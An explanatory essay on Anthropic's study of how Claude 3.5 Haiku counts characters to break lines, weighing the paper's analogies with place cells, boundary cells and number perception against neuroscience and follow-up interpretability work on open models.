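# Place cells, boundary cells and visual illusions as analogies in "When Models Manipulate Manifolds"

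## Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the paper's comparisons with brains

Line breaking is the task of choosing where one line of text ends and the next begins. Language models often have to predict line breaks because much of their training text, including source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings, has a fixed width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic worked out how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, does this. They found that Haiku keeps a running count of the characters in the current line and compares that count with the width of earlier lines.

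"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's counting features with place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. It compares the model's end-of-line features with boundary cells, which fire when a wall or edge is at a particular distance. The paper also describes inputs built to disrupt the model's count and compares them with visual illusions.

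### Counting characters without seeing a page

Someone writing a birthday card can see the edge of the card, but a language model receives only a list of numbers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a whole number. From these numbers, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Haiku's tokens average about four and a half characters, but a token's number doesn't indicate its length. A newline is also a token, so to break a line correctly, the model must give the newline a high probability at the right point.

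The character count is the number of characters since the last newline, including the current token. The line width is the maximum line length, which the model must infer from earlier lines. Subtracting the character count from the line width gives the number of characters remaining, and the next word fits if it needs no more than that.

In the archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) print the example used throughout the study, a passage about choosing a metal, wrapped at 50 characters. The first line has 49 characters and the second has 47. The third stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called", at 42 characters, which leaves room for eight more. The natural continuation is "aluminum" and a full stop, which needs ten characters including the space before it. The correct next token is therefore a newline, and Haiku gives it a probability of 0.79. A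 second prompt changes the atomic number to 50. The next word is then "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so "tin" is the correct next token. Because the prompts differ only in the atomic number, the model has to identify the element as well as count characters to get both right.

The prompt does not state that the width is 50. Each newline gives a lower bound on the width, because the last word fit, and an upper bound, because the next word did not. The first line puts the width between 49 and 52, since adding "the" would have made 53 characters, and the second line does not narrow this range. At a width of 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit, so even a perfect reader of these two lines would have some doubt about the newline. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Haiku makes approximate use of the lengths of earlier lines, but they did not determine how close it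 comes to the best possible inference from such bounds.

To measure line breaking systematically, the researchers took varied prose, removed every newline, and rewrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, always breaking at the last word boundary that fits. At a width of 40, the first line of the Gettysburg Address ends after "Four score and seven years ago our", at 34 characters, because "fathers" would take it to 42. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right positions with high probability. Even with a perfect count, the model would make some errors because it can be wrong about which word comes next. The researchers know the true character count and line width at every token, so they can also plot any activity inside the model against these values.

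Line breaking is also easy for language models, which is part of why the researchers chose it. They cite work by Michaud and others, who sorted the skills of a model with only 70 million parameters into clusters and found newline prediction in fixed-width text among the top 400. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the mechanism they found is so clean because Claude 3.5 Haiku does the task so well.

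### Inside the model

Haiku is a transformer, a network that processes its tokens through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads select earlier tokens and copy information from them into the residual stream of the current one. Information passes between tokens only through these heads, so the model needs them to keep a count over a whole line.

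A feature is a direction in the residual stream that is active for a recognisable kind of input. To find features, researchers train a separate tool called a sparse dictionary, which rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features out of many. The dictionary in this study had ten million features, some of which are active only at certain character counts. One feature, active on the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55.

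The same activity can also be described as movement along a curve. As the count rises, one feature fades while the next grows, and the residual stream moves smoothly along the curve. Such a curve or surface, along which the model represents a continuous quantity (here a count), is called a feature manifold. One can read the count either from which features are active and how strongly, or from the position on the curve. The researchers compare single features with single neurons, and the curve with the joint activity of many neurons.

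To see how the pieces fit together on the aluminum prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others. The computation has three steps:

1. Attention heads add up the lengths of individual tokens. This produces features for the character count and for the line width.
2. Further attention heads, the boundary heads, compare the count with the width and activate features for the characters remaining.
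3. The model combines the characters remaining with the length of the word it is about to produce. If the word is too long, a late feature raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of the word.

In the aluminum prompt, the two strongest inputs to that late feature were a feature for producing "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching end of the line.

### Place cells and boundary cells

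A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain with a central role in memory. John O'Keefe and John Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in 1971, in rats. Burgess (2014) reports in *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* that only 8 of their 76 putative neurons responded to the animal's location, while others responded to arousal, attention or movement, or in ways nobody could interpret. But the last seven cells they recorded were all place cells, which suggested to O'Keefe that the electrodes had finally reached the right spot. Later experiments supported this by showing that, in the two main regions of the hippocampus, most of the principal neurons active in a given environment are place cells. O'Keefe received half of the 2014 Nobel Prize for the discovery.

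The method for recording place cells has changed little. Researchers implant fine electrodes in the hippocampus and let the rat forage for scattered food. An overhead camera tracks the rat with the help of a small light on its head, as BrainFacts' *Human Grid Cells* describes. The researchers then colour a map of the floor by the cell's average firing rate at each spot. A typical place cell's map has one patch of high activity, called the place field. Tetrodes, which are bundles of four fine wires, made it easier to tell neighbouring neurons apart, and Matt Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded enough place cells at once to reconstruct where the rat was. Gurnee and colleagues refer to place cells "in mice", but researchers first found them in rats. Dickmann, Korte and colleagues (2026) note in *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* that researchers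 have since identified them in humans as well.

Boundary cells were predicted before anyone recorded them. In 1996 O'Keefe and Neil Burgess recorded place cells in rectangular boxes of different proportions. O'Keefe had hoped to find the point at which the rat's map of one box gives way to a new map, but the switch did not happen. Lever (2026), in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*, recalls that O'Keefe described the resulting paper as "what you can learn from an interesting failure". When the box stretched, the place fields stretched along the same axis. Burgess explained this with a model in which each place cell sums several inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Each input peaks when a wall lies at a particular distance and compass direction from the rat. Later versions of the model assigned these inputs to a hypothetical type of neuron,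 the boundary vector cell.

Lever saw the first candidates in 2003, in the subiculum, a region next to the hippocampus proper. In their full report, *Boundary Vector Cells in the Subiculum of the Hippocampal Formation*, Lever, Burton and colleagues (2009) described 36 such cells from six rats and estimated that they make up at most 24% of the cells in that area. They also tested the model's prediction that a new barrier in the middle of the box should give a cell a second firing field alongside the barrier, and all three cells they tested gained one. The cells responded to a sheer drop much as they did to a wall, and 14 of 17 kept broadly the same firing pattern on a platform without walls.

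Solstad, Boccara and colleagues (2008), in *Representation of Geometric Borders in the Entorhinal Cortex*, found "border cells" in a neighbouring region. These cells fire when the animal is close to an edge, and they make up less than a tenth of the local cells. Some may be boundary vector cells with a short preferred distance, as Lever and colleagues suggest, but others fire along only part of a wall, or along every wall, and do not fit that description. "Boundary cell" is a loose name for both types, which affects the comparison with Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues cite the border-cell paper, but their description of cells that "activate at specific distances from environmental boundaries" fits boundary vector cells better.

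### What the researchers claim

In the introduction, Gurnee and colleagues call the model's representations of position "in some ways quite similar" to neurons in mammals that perform analogous tasks, and "in other ways unique to the constraints of the residual stream". Five more specific comparisons follow.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" calls the counting features "analogous to place cells on a 1-D track". A line of text has only one dimension, and the character count corresponds to distance along the track. In both cases, according to the paper, a set of discrete elements, each active over its own range of values, represents a continuous variable. The paper says the same of curve detectors in vision models, so the resemblance is not unique to brains. The comparison with Haiku involves only place cells, which the review cited in the paper, *Place cells, grid cells, and the brain's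 spatial representation system* (Moser, Kropff and Moser, 2008), treats as one part of a larger circuit.

The boundary-cell comparison has the same form. "When Models Manipulate Manifolds" describes both the features and the cells as coming in families "with varied receptive fields and offsets", meaning that different members respond at different distances from the edge and over wider or narrower ranges.

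The paper also compares Haiku with brains on dilation, the widening of tuning curves as the quantity grows. A tuning curve plots the response of a cell or feature against the quantity it tracks, and Haiku's counting features respond over wider ranges at higher counts. The researchers call this widening a common characteristic of "biological perception of numbers". They cite studies of how people and animals perceive quantity, one of which measured activity in the human parietal cortex. This evidence comes from a different brain system than the evidence on place cells, so the two comparisons together don't show that Haiku matches a single part of the brain.

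"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" also describes the arrangement of features along a low-dimensional manifold as an instance of "a common motif in biological cognition". This is the broadest of the five comparisons and names no particular type of cell.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" is most cautious in its comparison with visual illusions. Inserting the characters "@@" into the aluminum prompt disrupts the newline prediction, and the paper calls the parallel with human illusions "suggestive" while "not claiming any direct analogy". It offers "one possible interpretation", that in both cases a habit learned from experience is misapplied to a misleading cue. The paper also says the analogies with place cells and boundary cells "are not perfect", but it expects "fruitful conceptual overlap" between neuroscience and the study of neural networks.

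### Three things an analogy can assert

Someone who compares part of a model to part of a brain may mean that the two have similar responses, a similar mechanism, or a similar reason for existing. One of these claims can be true while another is false, so each needs its own evidence.

Similar responses are the easiest to establish, by recording both systems and comparing their tuning curves. To show a similar mechanism, one has to find out how each system produces its responses, by tracing the inputs or by changing something inside and watching the effect. A place cell in Burgess's model sums signals about walls, whereas a counting feature in Haiku depends on attention heads that sum the lengths of tokens, yet both processes could produce tuning curves of the same shape. To show a similar reason for existing, one has to explain why evolution, learning or training favoured the arrangement,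 and argue that both systems faced the same problem or constraint.

In neuroscience, the analogy of a map in the brain is a better guide to what neural activity represents than to how the brain arranges it. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in the 1940s that a rat learning a maze forms "something like a field map" in its brain. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* calls the phrase unfortunate in hindsight because it suggests a flat sheet, and the brain has nothing of the kind. Two place cells with neighbouring place fields need not sit next to each other in the hippocampus. The analogy does hold as a correspondence between neural activity and the world, which would let an animal work out, say, the shortest path between two places.

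Gurnee and colleagues mostly claim that parts of the model respond in similar ways to place cells and boundary cells. Their remark that mammals "perform analogous tasks" suggests that these parts and the cells also exist for similar reasons, though they do not argue for this at that point. In the passage on illusions, they hint that a similar mechanism, a misapplied habit, is at work in the model and in people, but they hedge this comparison the most.

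It is also hard to tell whether boundary cells and Haiku's end-of-line features exist for similar reasons, because researchers haven't settled why brains have boundary cells. One long-standing idea is that boundaries anchor an animal's internal map and correct the errors that build up as it crosses open ground. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (2026) proposes that boundary responses emerge in a system that learns to predict where the animal will go next. In a model trained to do this on the paths of real rodents, 36% of the units met the criterion for boundary vector cells, compared with 41% of the cells recorded in the subiculum. The similar proportions are weak evidence about purpose, since other kinds of learning might produce them too. If this account is right, though, boundary cells and Haiku's end-of-line features both result from learning to predict what comes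 next.

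## Response profiles of counting features and place cells

Gurnee and colleagues identified Haiku's counting features by plotting each feature's activity against the character count, much as neuroscientists map place cells, but only after other methods had failed.

### How the researchers found the features

Gurnee and colleagues started with probes and patching. A probe is a simple statistical model trained to read a quantity off a network's internal activity. Patching means replacing some of that activity and watching how the output changes. They made little progress with either method because they did not yet know what to look for. They had not separated line width from character count, and they trained probes for a mixture of token position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly. They also did not expect the model to keep the line width only on newline tokens.

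The researchers got their first clue from the sparse dictionary. In their first attribution graph, one important feature seemed to respond to previous lines of 40 to 60 characters, and another to current character counts of 35 to 50. Several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which suggested that they were parts of something continuous. Dozens of features were active on text with line breaks, and the researchers could not see how they differed by reading example passages. The differences became clear only when the researchers averaged each feature's activity at each count on the rewrapped texts.

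Although this step resembles mapping a place field, Gurnee and colleagues do not credit neuroscience with it or any other step. The precedent they name for the shape of the curve comes from Inception v1, an image classifier with features that detect curved edges at particular orientations. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, had predicted that such features would lie on a rippled curve, and Liv Gorton later found the ripples. So the place-cell comparison seems to describe features the researchers had already found, and there is no sign that it helped them find any.

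### Ten features on one curve

Ten features have smooth tuning curves and vary strongly with the character count. Their ranges overlap, so about two features are active for most counts. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, for example, the active features are one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and one for roughly 45 to 65.

The researchers also looked at the residual stream without the dictionary. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with that count. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages trace something like a helix in the first three directions and trace a more complicated twist in the other three. When the researchers rebuilt the residual stream from the ten features alone,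 the resulting curve stayed close to the original, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

The 95% figure describes averages, and individual tokens are noisier. Probes trained on activations after layer 1 to identify the correct count among 150 had a root mean squared error of 5 characters. That error is large for this task, because in the aluminum prompt the next word and its full stop are only two characters too long for the line. The estimate becomes more precise in later layers.

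A much simpler probe, a linear regression that looks for the count along one straight direction, also accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count after layer 1. The model could still store the count on a curve. You can tell how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height, even though the staircase is curved.

### Rats on a linear track

The recordings closest to Haiku's task come from rats on a linear track. *Place cells, grid cells, and the brain's spatial representation system* describes experiments in which rats ran from a movable start box to a fixed goal. At first, the firing of place cells depended on the distance from the start box, wherever the researchers had put it. Soon afterwards, the firing shifted to align with the landmarks around the track. The early part of the run matches Haiku's task well, with the newline as the start box. The later correction has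 no obvious counterpart, because nothing in a line of ordinary prose marks how far along the line a word is.

Place cells also rearrange their fields between environments, which is called remapping. The same cells help map different boxes, but the relationship between their fields changes, and a new wall colour can be enough to cause this. The ten counting features do not seem to do anything similar. In "When Models Manipulate Manifolds", each feature has a smooth tuning curve even after averaging over varied prose at 28 line widths. If the features swapped ranges from one width to the next, averaging would blur these curves. Place fields also stretch with the box, but the features' ranges do not stretch with the line.

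The two systems match better in how they combine position with other information. A place cell's firing rate can change with, for example, the colour of the box while its field stays in the same place. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that cover the same counts, about 20 to 45, but differ in their response to line width. One is active at all widths, another responds most to long lines, and the third responds most to counts close to the end of the line.

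A tuning curve also leaves out the timing of a place cell's firing. As a rat crosses a place field on a track, the cell fires earlier in each successive cycle of the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in the hippocampus. This timing adds information about where the rat is within the field. A feature in Haiku has only one level of activity per token, so it has no comparable timing.

### Widening tuning curves

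Gurnee and colleagues cite two papers when they compare the dilation of Haiku's tuning curves with the perception of number. One, Dehaene's *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, discusses recordings that Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller made in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys judged whether two displays had the same number of dots. A neuron might respond most to three dots, less to two or four, and not at all to one or five. The tuning curves were symmetrical and equally wide on a logarithmic scale, so on an ordinary scale they were lopsided and their width grew in proportion to the number. The exact law remained open because a power function fitted almost as well and the neurons' preferred numbers ran only from 1 to 5.

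The human evidence is less direct, because it comes from brain imaging. Piazza and Dehaene (2004), in *Tuning curves for approximate numerosity in the human intraparietal sulcus*, showed people sets of items that varied in number. A region of the parietal cortex on both sides of the brain responded to changes in number, and the shape of the response again suggested a compressed scale.

Haiku's features widen in the same direction as these curves, but it is unclear whether they follow the same law. Gurnee and colleagues describe the widths as "slowly dilating" and do not report a logarithmic fit. The two features on "called" are both about 20 characters wide. If width grew in strict proportion to the count, the one that starts at 45 would reach about 71, not 65. The ranges are rounded, so this comparison is inconclusive, but it does not support a strict logarithmic scale.

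The causes may differ too. The monkeys saw each number about equally often in training, and Dehaene takes the compressed scale as evidence of how a brain without language naturally represents number. Haiku's dilation may come from having less training on high counts, since every line passes through a count of 10 but few reach 140. Errors may also build up as the model adds more token lengths together. Neither explanation has been tested, and adding up lengths can't be the only cause of dilation in language models, since their representations of the years of the twentieth century are dilated too.

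Dilation does not clearly support the comparison with place cells. *Place cells, grid cells, and the brain's spatial representation system* describes place fields whose size varies with the cell's position along the hippocampus, from the dorsal end to the ventral end. To match Haiku, fields would have to widen with distance from the start of the track, and Gurnee and colleagues cite no recordings that show this.

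### Why the count lies on a rippled curve

If a model placed 150 counts along a straight line, the line would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish despite noise. Length is a problem in a transformer because its layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it, which preserves mostly direction. Points on a straight line can never differ in direction by more than 180 degrees, which leaves little more than one degree for each of the 150 counts.

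At the other extreme, the model could give every count its own dimension, at right angles to all the others. The counts would be easy to tell apart, but they would take up 150 dimensions that the model needs for other things. This arrangement would also suit a noisy estimate poorly, because the vector for 42 would be no closer to the vector for 43 than to the vector for 120. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise. Nearby counts have similar vectors, distant counts have clearly different ones, and all the vectors can have about the same length.

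Packing a long curve into few dimensions causes ringing, which shows up in the cosine similarity between vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In Haiku, the vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, but as the counts get further apart, the similarity turns negative and then positive again.

Gurnee and colleagues derive this from a simplified case. Suppose we want 150 vectors of equal length, each similar to its close neighbours and at right angles to all the rest. The counts are arranged in a circle to avoid dealing with the two ends of a line. The similarities we want form a 150-by-150 table. Each row has a narrow peak, is zero elsewhere, and is a copy of the row above shifted by one place.

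With 150 dimensions, we can match the table exactly. With fewer, the best least-squares approximation keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the patterns that contribute most to the table. For a table made of shifted copies, these patterns are sine and cosine waves, so we have to approximate a narrow peak with a few broad waves.

Five dimensions have room for a constant and two waves, because each wave needs both a sine and a cosine. If the peak we wanted was very narrow, all five patterns have nearly equal weight, and the similarity between two counts that are *d* steps apart is

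s(d) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5, where θ = 360° × d / 150.

This equals 1 when *d* is 0 and falls to zero at 30 steps. It reaches its lowest value, −0.25, at about 44 steps, then rises to 0.2 at 75 steps, on the opposite side of the circle. The main peak is much wider than the one we asked for, and a second, smaller peak appears where we asked for zero. Adding dimensions makes the main peak narrower and produces more ripples around it.

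The waves approximate Haiku's real curve well. They explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, even though they don't account for dilation. The researchers also got ripples from a simulation with no waves built in. They put 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others, and let the points settle.

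These patterns don't depend on neurons or on space. Similar curves appear in language models' representations of colours and dates, and ringing appears in the vectors that the older model GPT-2 learned for token positions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a much simpler network to compress records of which words occur together in Wikipedia text. The network represented the months of the year in order around a circle, because neighbouring months tend to occur together. When the network was given more dimensions, the representations of the months moved towards right angles to one another and the circle disappeared.

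Prieto and colleagues distinguish this from geometry that a network learns because it has to calculate with a value, such as a city's coordinates. They did not study character counts, but Haiku's count looks more like the second case, because the model has to compare it with the line width. Either way, an ordered quantity and a limited number of dimensions can be enough to produce a curve, so finding one in Haiku is only weak evidence of a special resemblance to the hippocampus.

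Neuroscientists have proposed a similar construction for place cells. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. *Place cells, grid cells, and the brain's spatial representation system* describes a computer model in which adding up 10 to 50 grid cells with different spacings produced a single place field in a small box. Here too, repeating waves add up to one local peak. The model shows how a brain could build place fields, but not that a shortage of dimensions forced it to. Gurnee and colleagues offer no evidence that the hippocampus has such a shortage.

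### Whether the dictionary creates the resemblance

A place cell is a physical cell, and an electrode can record its spikes regardless of what the researcher believes about maps. Counting features, however, are extracted with a sparse dictionary. Because only a few dictionary features can be active at a time, this method favors assigning different features to different stretches of a long curve. The tuning curves might therefore reflect the dictionary more than Haiku.

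Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give this objection some support in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They point out that a dictionary can capture a curve either with a small group of features that are all active along the whole curve and work like coordinates, or with local features that each cover one stretch. They tested this on artificial data with known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The result depended on how many features the dictionary could use at once. At about four, it found compact groups that worked like coordinates. With fewer or more, it broke the shapes up or spread them over many redundant features. The shapes were the same each time, so the differences came from the dictionary.

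Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. All five covered curves for years, days of the week and other quantities with many overlapping local features rather than compact groups. The researchers compare the smooth tuning curves of these features with those of neurons. Some of the features would be unusual as place cells. For example, most dictionaries learned year features that respond to the last digit and so peak once every ten years. For days of the week, the shape of the region each feature covered depended on the type of dictionary.

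Gurnee and colleagues have a partial reply. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on Haiku and got very similar tuning curves each time, including the gradual widening. If a dictionary could cut the curve anywhere, we might expect a larger one to cut it into more and finer pieces. They suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed point from which the features are laid out. The similar tuning curves show that the division into features is repeatable. But the researchers varied the dictionary's size and not its type, and type made a difference for days of the week in Llama.

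Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a dictionary. The six-dimensional curve comes from averaging the residual stream. The probes also respond over wider ranges at higher counts, although the researchers trained each one to detect a particular count without specifying how wide its response should be. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the curve, the ringing or the dilation. The division into ten units, which invites the comparison with single cells, is less secure. It would be safer to compare Haiku's curve with the joint activity of many place cells.

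A language model's closest equivalent to a cell is an artificial neuron, a fixed part of the network. Earlier studies found individual neurons that track a token's position in the text, but the evidence that Haiku represents character counts comes from features, probes and averages.

### Counting in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) of T-Tech looked for the same representation in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For three of the models they used existing dictionaries, two of them from other groups' public collections for Gemma and Llama. They found features with hill-shaped tuning curves, including one in Llama-3.1-8B that peaks near a count of 62 and one in Gemma-2-9B that peaks near 69. In each model, the peaks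 of the 20 most position-sensitive features covered almost the whole line. Local tuning to character count is therefore not limited to Haiku or to Anthropic's dictionary, but the objection still stands because these dictionaries are also sparse.

GPT-2-XL predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, so size alone did not determine which models could count. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training text matters more, particularly how much of it is formatted. The internal evidence of counting was also weaker in GPT-2. A linear probe explained at most 36% of the variance in the count, compared with 87% in Gemma-2-9B, and GPT-2's tuning curves were less clean.

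The open models also differ from Haiku in ways that affect how far the original result generalises. In Haiku, the count is easy to read after the first layers. In the seven open models that the researchers probed, the best layer for reading the count was never one of the first two, and in Gemma-3-4B it was layer 18. The curve was also simpler in the open models. Three directions held at least 94% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, and the helix was usually clear only in those three directions.

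Some of the difference may come from the test, because Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width. In the stronger models where they measured it, the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. A single width also makes it impossible to tell whether a feature tracks the character count or the distance to the end of the line. At a width of 150, a count of 62 always leaves 88 characters, so the Llama feature that peaks at 62 could be tracking either one.

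## How the model detects the end of a line, compared with boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses token lengths to compute the number of characters remaining in a line, so this part of the comparison with brains can cover mechanism as well as tuning curves.

### Building the count

The character count starts from the lengths of single tokens. Before its first layer, the model looks up a fixed vector for each token, and these vectors vary with token length. When the researchers averaged them by length, from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lay roughly on a circle.

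Attention heads then combine these lengths. A head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the tokens it can read, and its output is a weighted average of what it reads. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way for one head to count. The head starts with all its attention on the last newline and moves a fixed share to each token that follows. The newline adds nothing to the output, and every other token adds an amount proportional to its length, so the output grows with the count. If the share is one twentieth, no attention is left on the newline after 20 tokens, and the head can't count any further.

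Several attention heads in Haiku together estimate the number of characters in a line from the number of tokens, corrected for their length, rather than computing an exact sum. For about the first four tokens after a newline, one head in the first layer attends only to the newline, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. After about eight tokens, it no longer attends to the newline, and its output favours a count of 40, equivalent to eight tokens of five characters each. This estimate shifts down if the tokens are short and up if they are long. Other heads work the same way but stop attending to the newline at different points.

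Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Each first-layer head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the model adds the outputs together. The second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate.

Haiku seems to measure line width in a similar way, by counting from one newline to the next with a partly different set of attention heads. The researchers did not work out how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest line, or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

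### Counting and path integration

Animals can also estimate their position by adding up their own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014), in *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, write that the hippocampal map probably draws on information from both the surroundings and self-motion. Path integration becomes less accurate as small errors accumulate. According to *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex*, the firing of grid cells drifts as a mouse moves away from boundaries, and the drift resets when it meets one again.

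Haiku's count resembles path integration in that token lengths correspond to steps and each newline resets the count to zero. But a path integrator adds each new step to its previous estimate, whereas Haiku's first-layer heads recompute the count at every token by attending to earlier tokens in the line. An error at one token therefore doesn't pass to the next through these heads. The estimate may still get worse along the line because there are more token lengths to get wrong, but this differs from the drift of a path integrator, which carries earlier errors forward.

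### Lining up the count with the width

An attention head chooses which tokens to read by computing a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it might read, then taking the dot product of the query with each key. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. In a boundary head, the query encodes the character count and the newline's key encodes the line width.

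In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity that peaks at about 0.25 when the two numbers are equal. The boundary head's weights rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity of almost 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Because the rotation shifts the whole curve along itself, one head can detect the approaching end of a line of any width.

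A toy example shows how the rotation works. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from Haiku. Place 150 counts evenly around a circle, 2.4 degrees apart, and place the line widths around the circle in the same way. Then rotate the counts forward by five places, or 12 degrees. For a width of 50, the similarity at count *i* is

cos(2.4° × (*i* + 5 − 50)).

This peaks at 1 when the count is 45 and five characters remain. At a count of 40 it is still 0.98, so a head using this circle could hardly distinguish five remaining characters from ten.

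Now add a second circle on which the counts turn five times as fast, with 12 degrees between neighbours. The same shift of five places is now a rotation of 60 degrees, and the similarity at a count of 40 falls to 0.5. The fast circle has a weakness of its own, because it repeats every 30 counts and gives a perfect match at 15 as well as at 45. Averaging the two circles removes the false match:

| Character count | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
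|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Extra curvature helps because the slow circle gives the approximate position in the line and the fast one separates neighbouring counts. The leftover match at 15 is an example of ringing. It does little harm in Haiku because attention heads pass their scores through softmax, a function that gives the highest score a disproportionately large weight.

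A count stored along one straight direction would not work here, because the dot product would multiply the count by the line width. The result would keep growing as the line got longer, with no peak near the end.

### Three heads and a decision

One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain in a line, because its outputs can be similar for different counts. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. After finding one head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others. Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three, in several layers, and each head in a set rotates the curves by a different amount. In the set they describe, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between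 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs forms a curve on which the values are evenly spaced.

These heads activate the end-of-line features about a third of the way through the model. The features respond to the number of characters left in the line, regardless of the next word. Later features raise the probability of a newline when the next word is too long to fit, and others lower it when the word only just fits.

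Near the end of the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next token vary along perpendicular directions. If these are the axes of a graph, every case in which the token is too long lies on one side of a diagonal line, so the model can decide whether to start a new line using a single straight cut. The researchers found such a cut from averaged activity and tested it on real text, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. Given a random token that should come before a newline and a random one that should not, the cut ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors come from Haiku's guesses about the next word. The researchers also think there must be some further mechanism for words made of several tokens.

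### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether Haiku uses the count that its activity contains, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main directions of the count curve from one early layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions made Haiku's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed them otherwise.

The researchers also replaced one count with another at the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42. They subtracted the average activity for 42 and added the average activity for a different count. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they made the change only within the six dimensions of the count curve. Ablation and substitution gave similar results for the characters remaining, which needed only two dimensions. The ablation shows that line breaking depends on these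 directions. The substitution was done on only one prompt, but it is stronger evidence that the directions represent a count, because Haiku behaved as if the line had a different length.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran a similar ablation on the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the distance in characters between the model's first predicted newline and the correct position. At a width of 150, removing the three main directions of the count at layer 5 raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

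The researchers then tested whether a tidier curve would make Llama better at breaking lines. Llama's counts lie near a helix, each turn of which is about as long as the slow circle in the toy example. The researchers trained a small set of added weights to pull the counts towards an ideal helix, without scoring the model's predictions. Across line widths of up to 300 characters, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training on the correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

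When Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaned-up helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so the tidier helix does not seem to explain most of the improvement. One possible reason is that the three probes they used to define the helix found directions from which the count can be read but which the model hardly uses. Removing those directions did little harm at widths of up to 150. The training also changed activity outside the helix. Copying the 1,024 directions that had changed most, out of 4,096, recovered about 68% of the improvement.

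The shape of the helix also mattered less than expected. When the researchers trained Llama so that a probe along one straight direction read the correct count, the error fell to 7.9, nearly as low as with the helix. These experiments are good evidence that Llama uses a character count to break lines, but weaker evidence that it needs a helix to do so.

### Which boundary cells fit best

The border cells in the paper that Gurnee and colleagues cite fire close to an edge and differ mainly in which walls they respond to. *Border cells without theta rhythmicity in the medial prefrontal cortex* reports that 52 of 69 border cells in the entorhinal cortex fired along a single wall, and the other 17 along two, three or four. Haiku has only one edge to detect, the end of the line, and its heads differ in how far away they detect it.

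Boundary vector cells in the subiculum are a better match, though their preferred distances are less evenly spread than those of Haiku's features. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* found that recorded cells favour short distances, whereas standard versions of the boundary vector cell model spread the distances evenly. On this point, Haiku's features resemble the theoretical model more than the real cells.

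A counting feature is active at a certain distance from the last newline, which marks the start of the line, and that distance does not change with the line width. A boundary vector cell tuned to the wall at the start of a track would have the same kind of tuning curve. In one dimension, tuning curves alone are not enough to tell whether the counting features are more like place cells or like boundary cells that measure from the start of the line.

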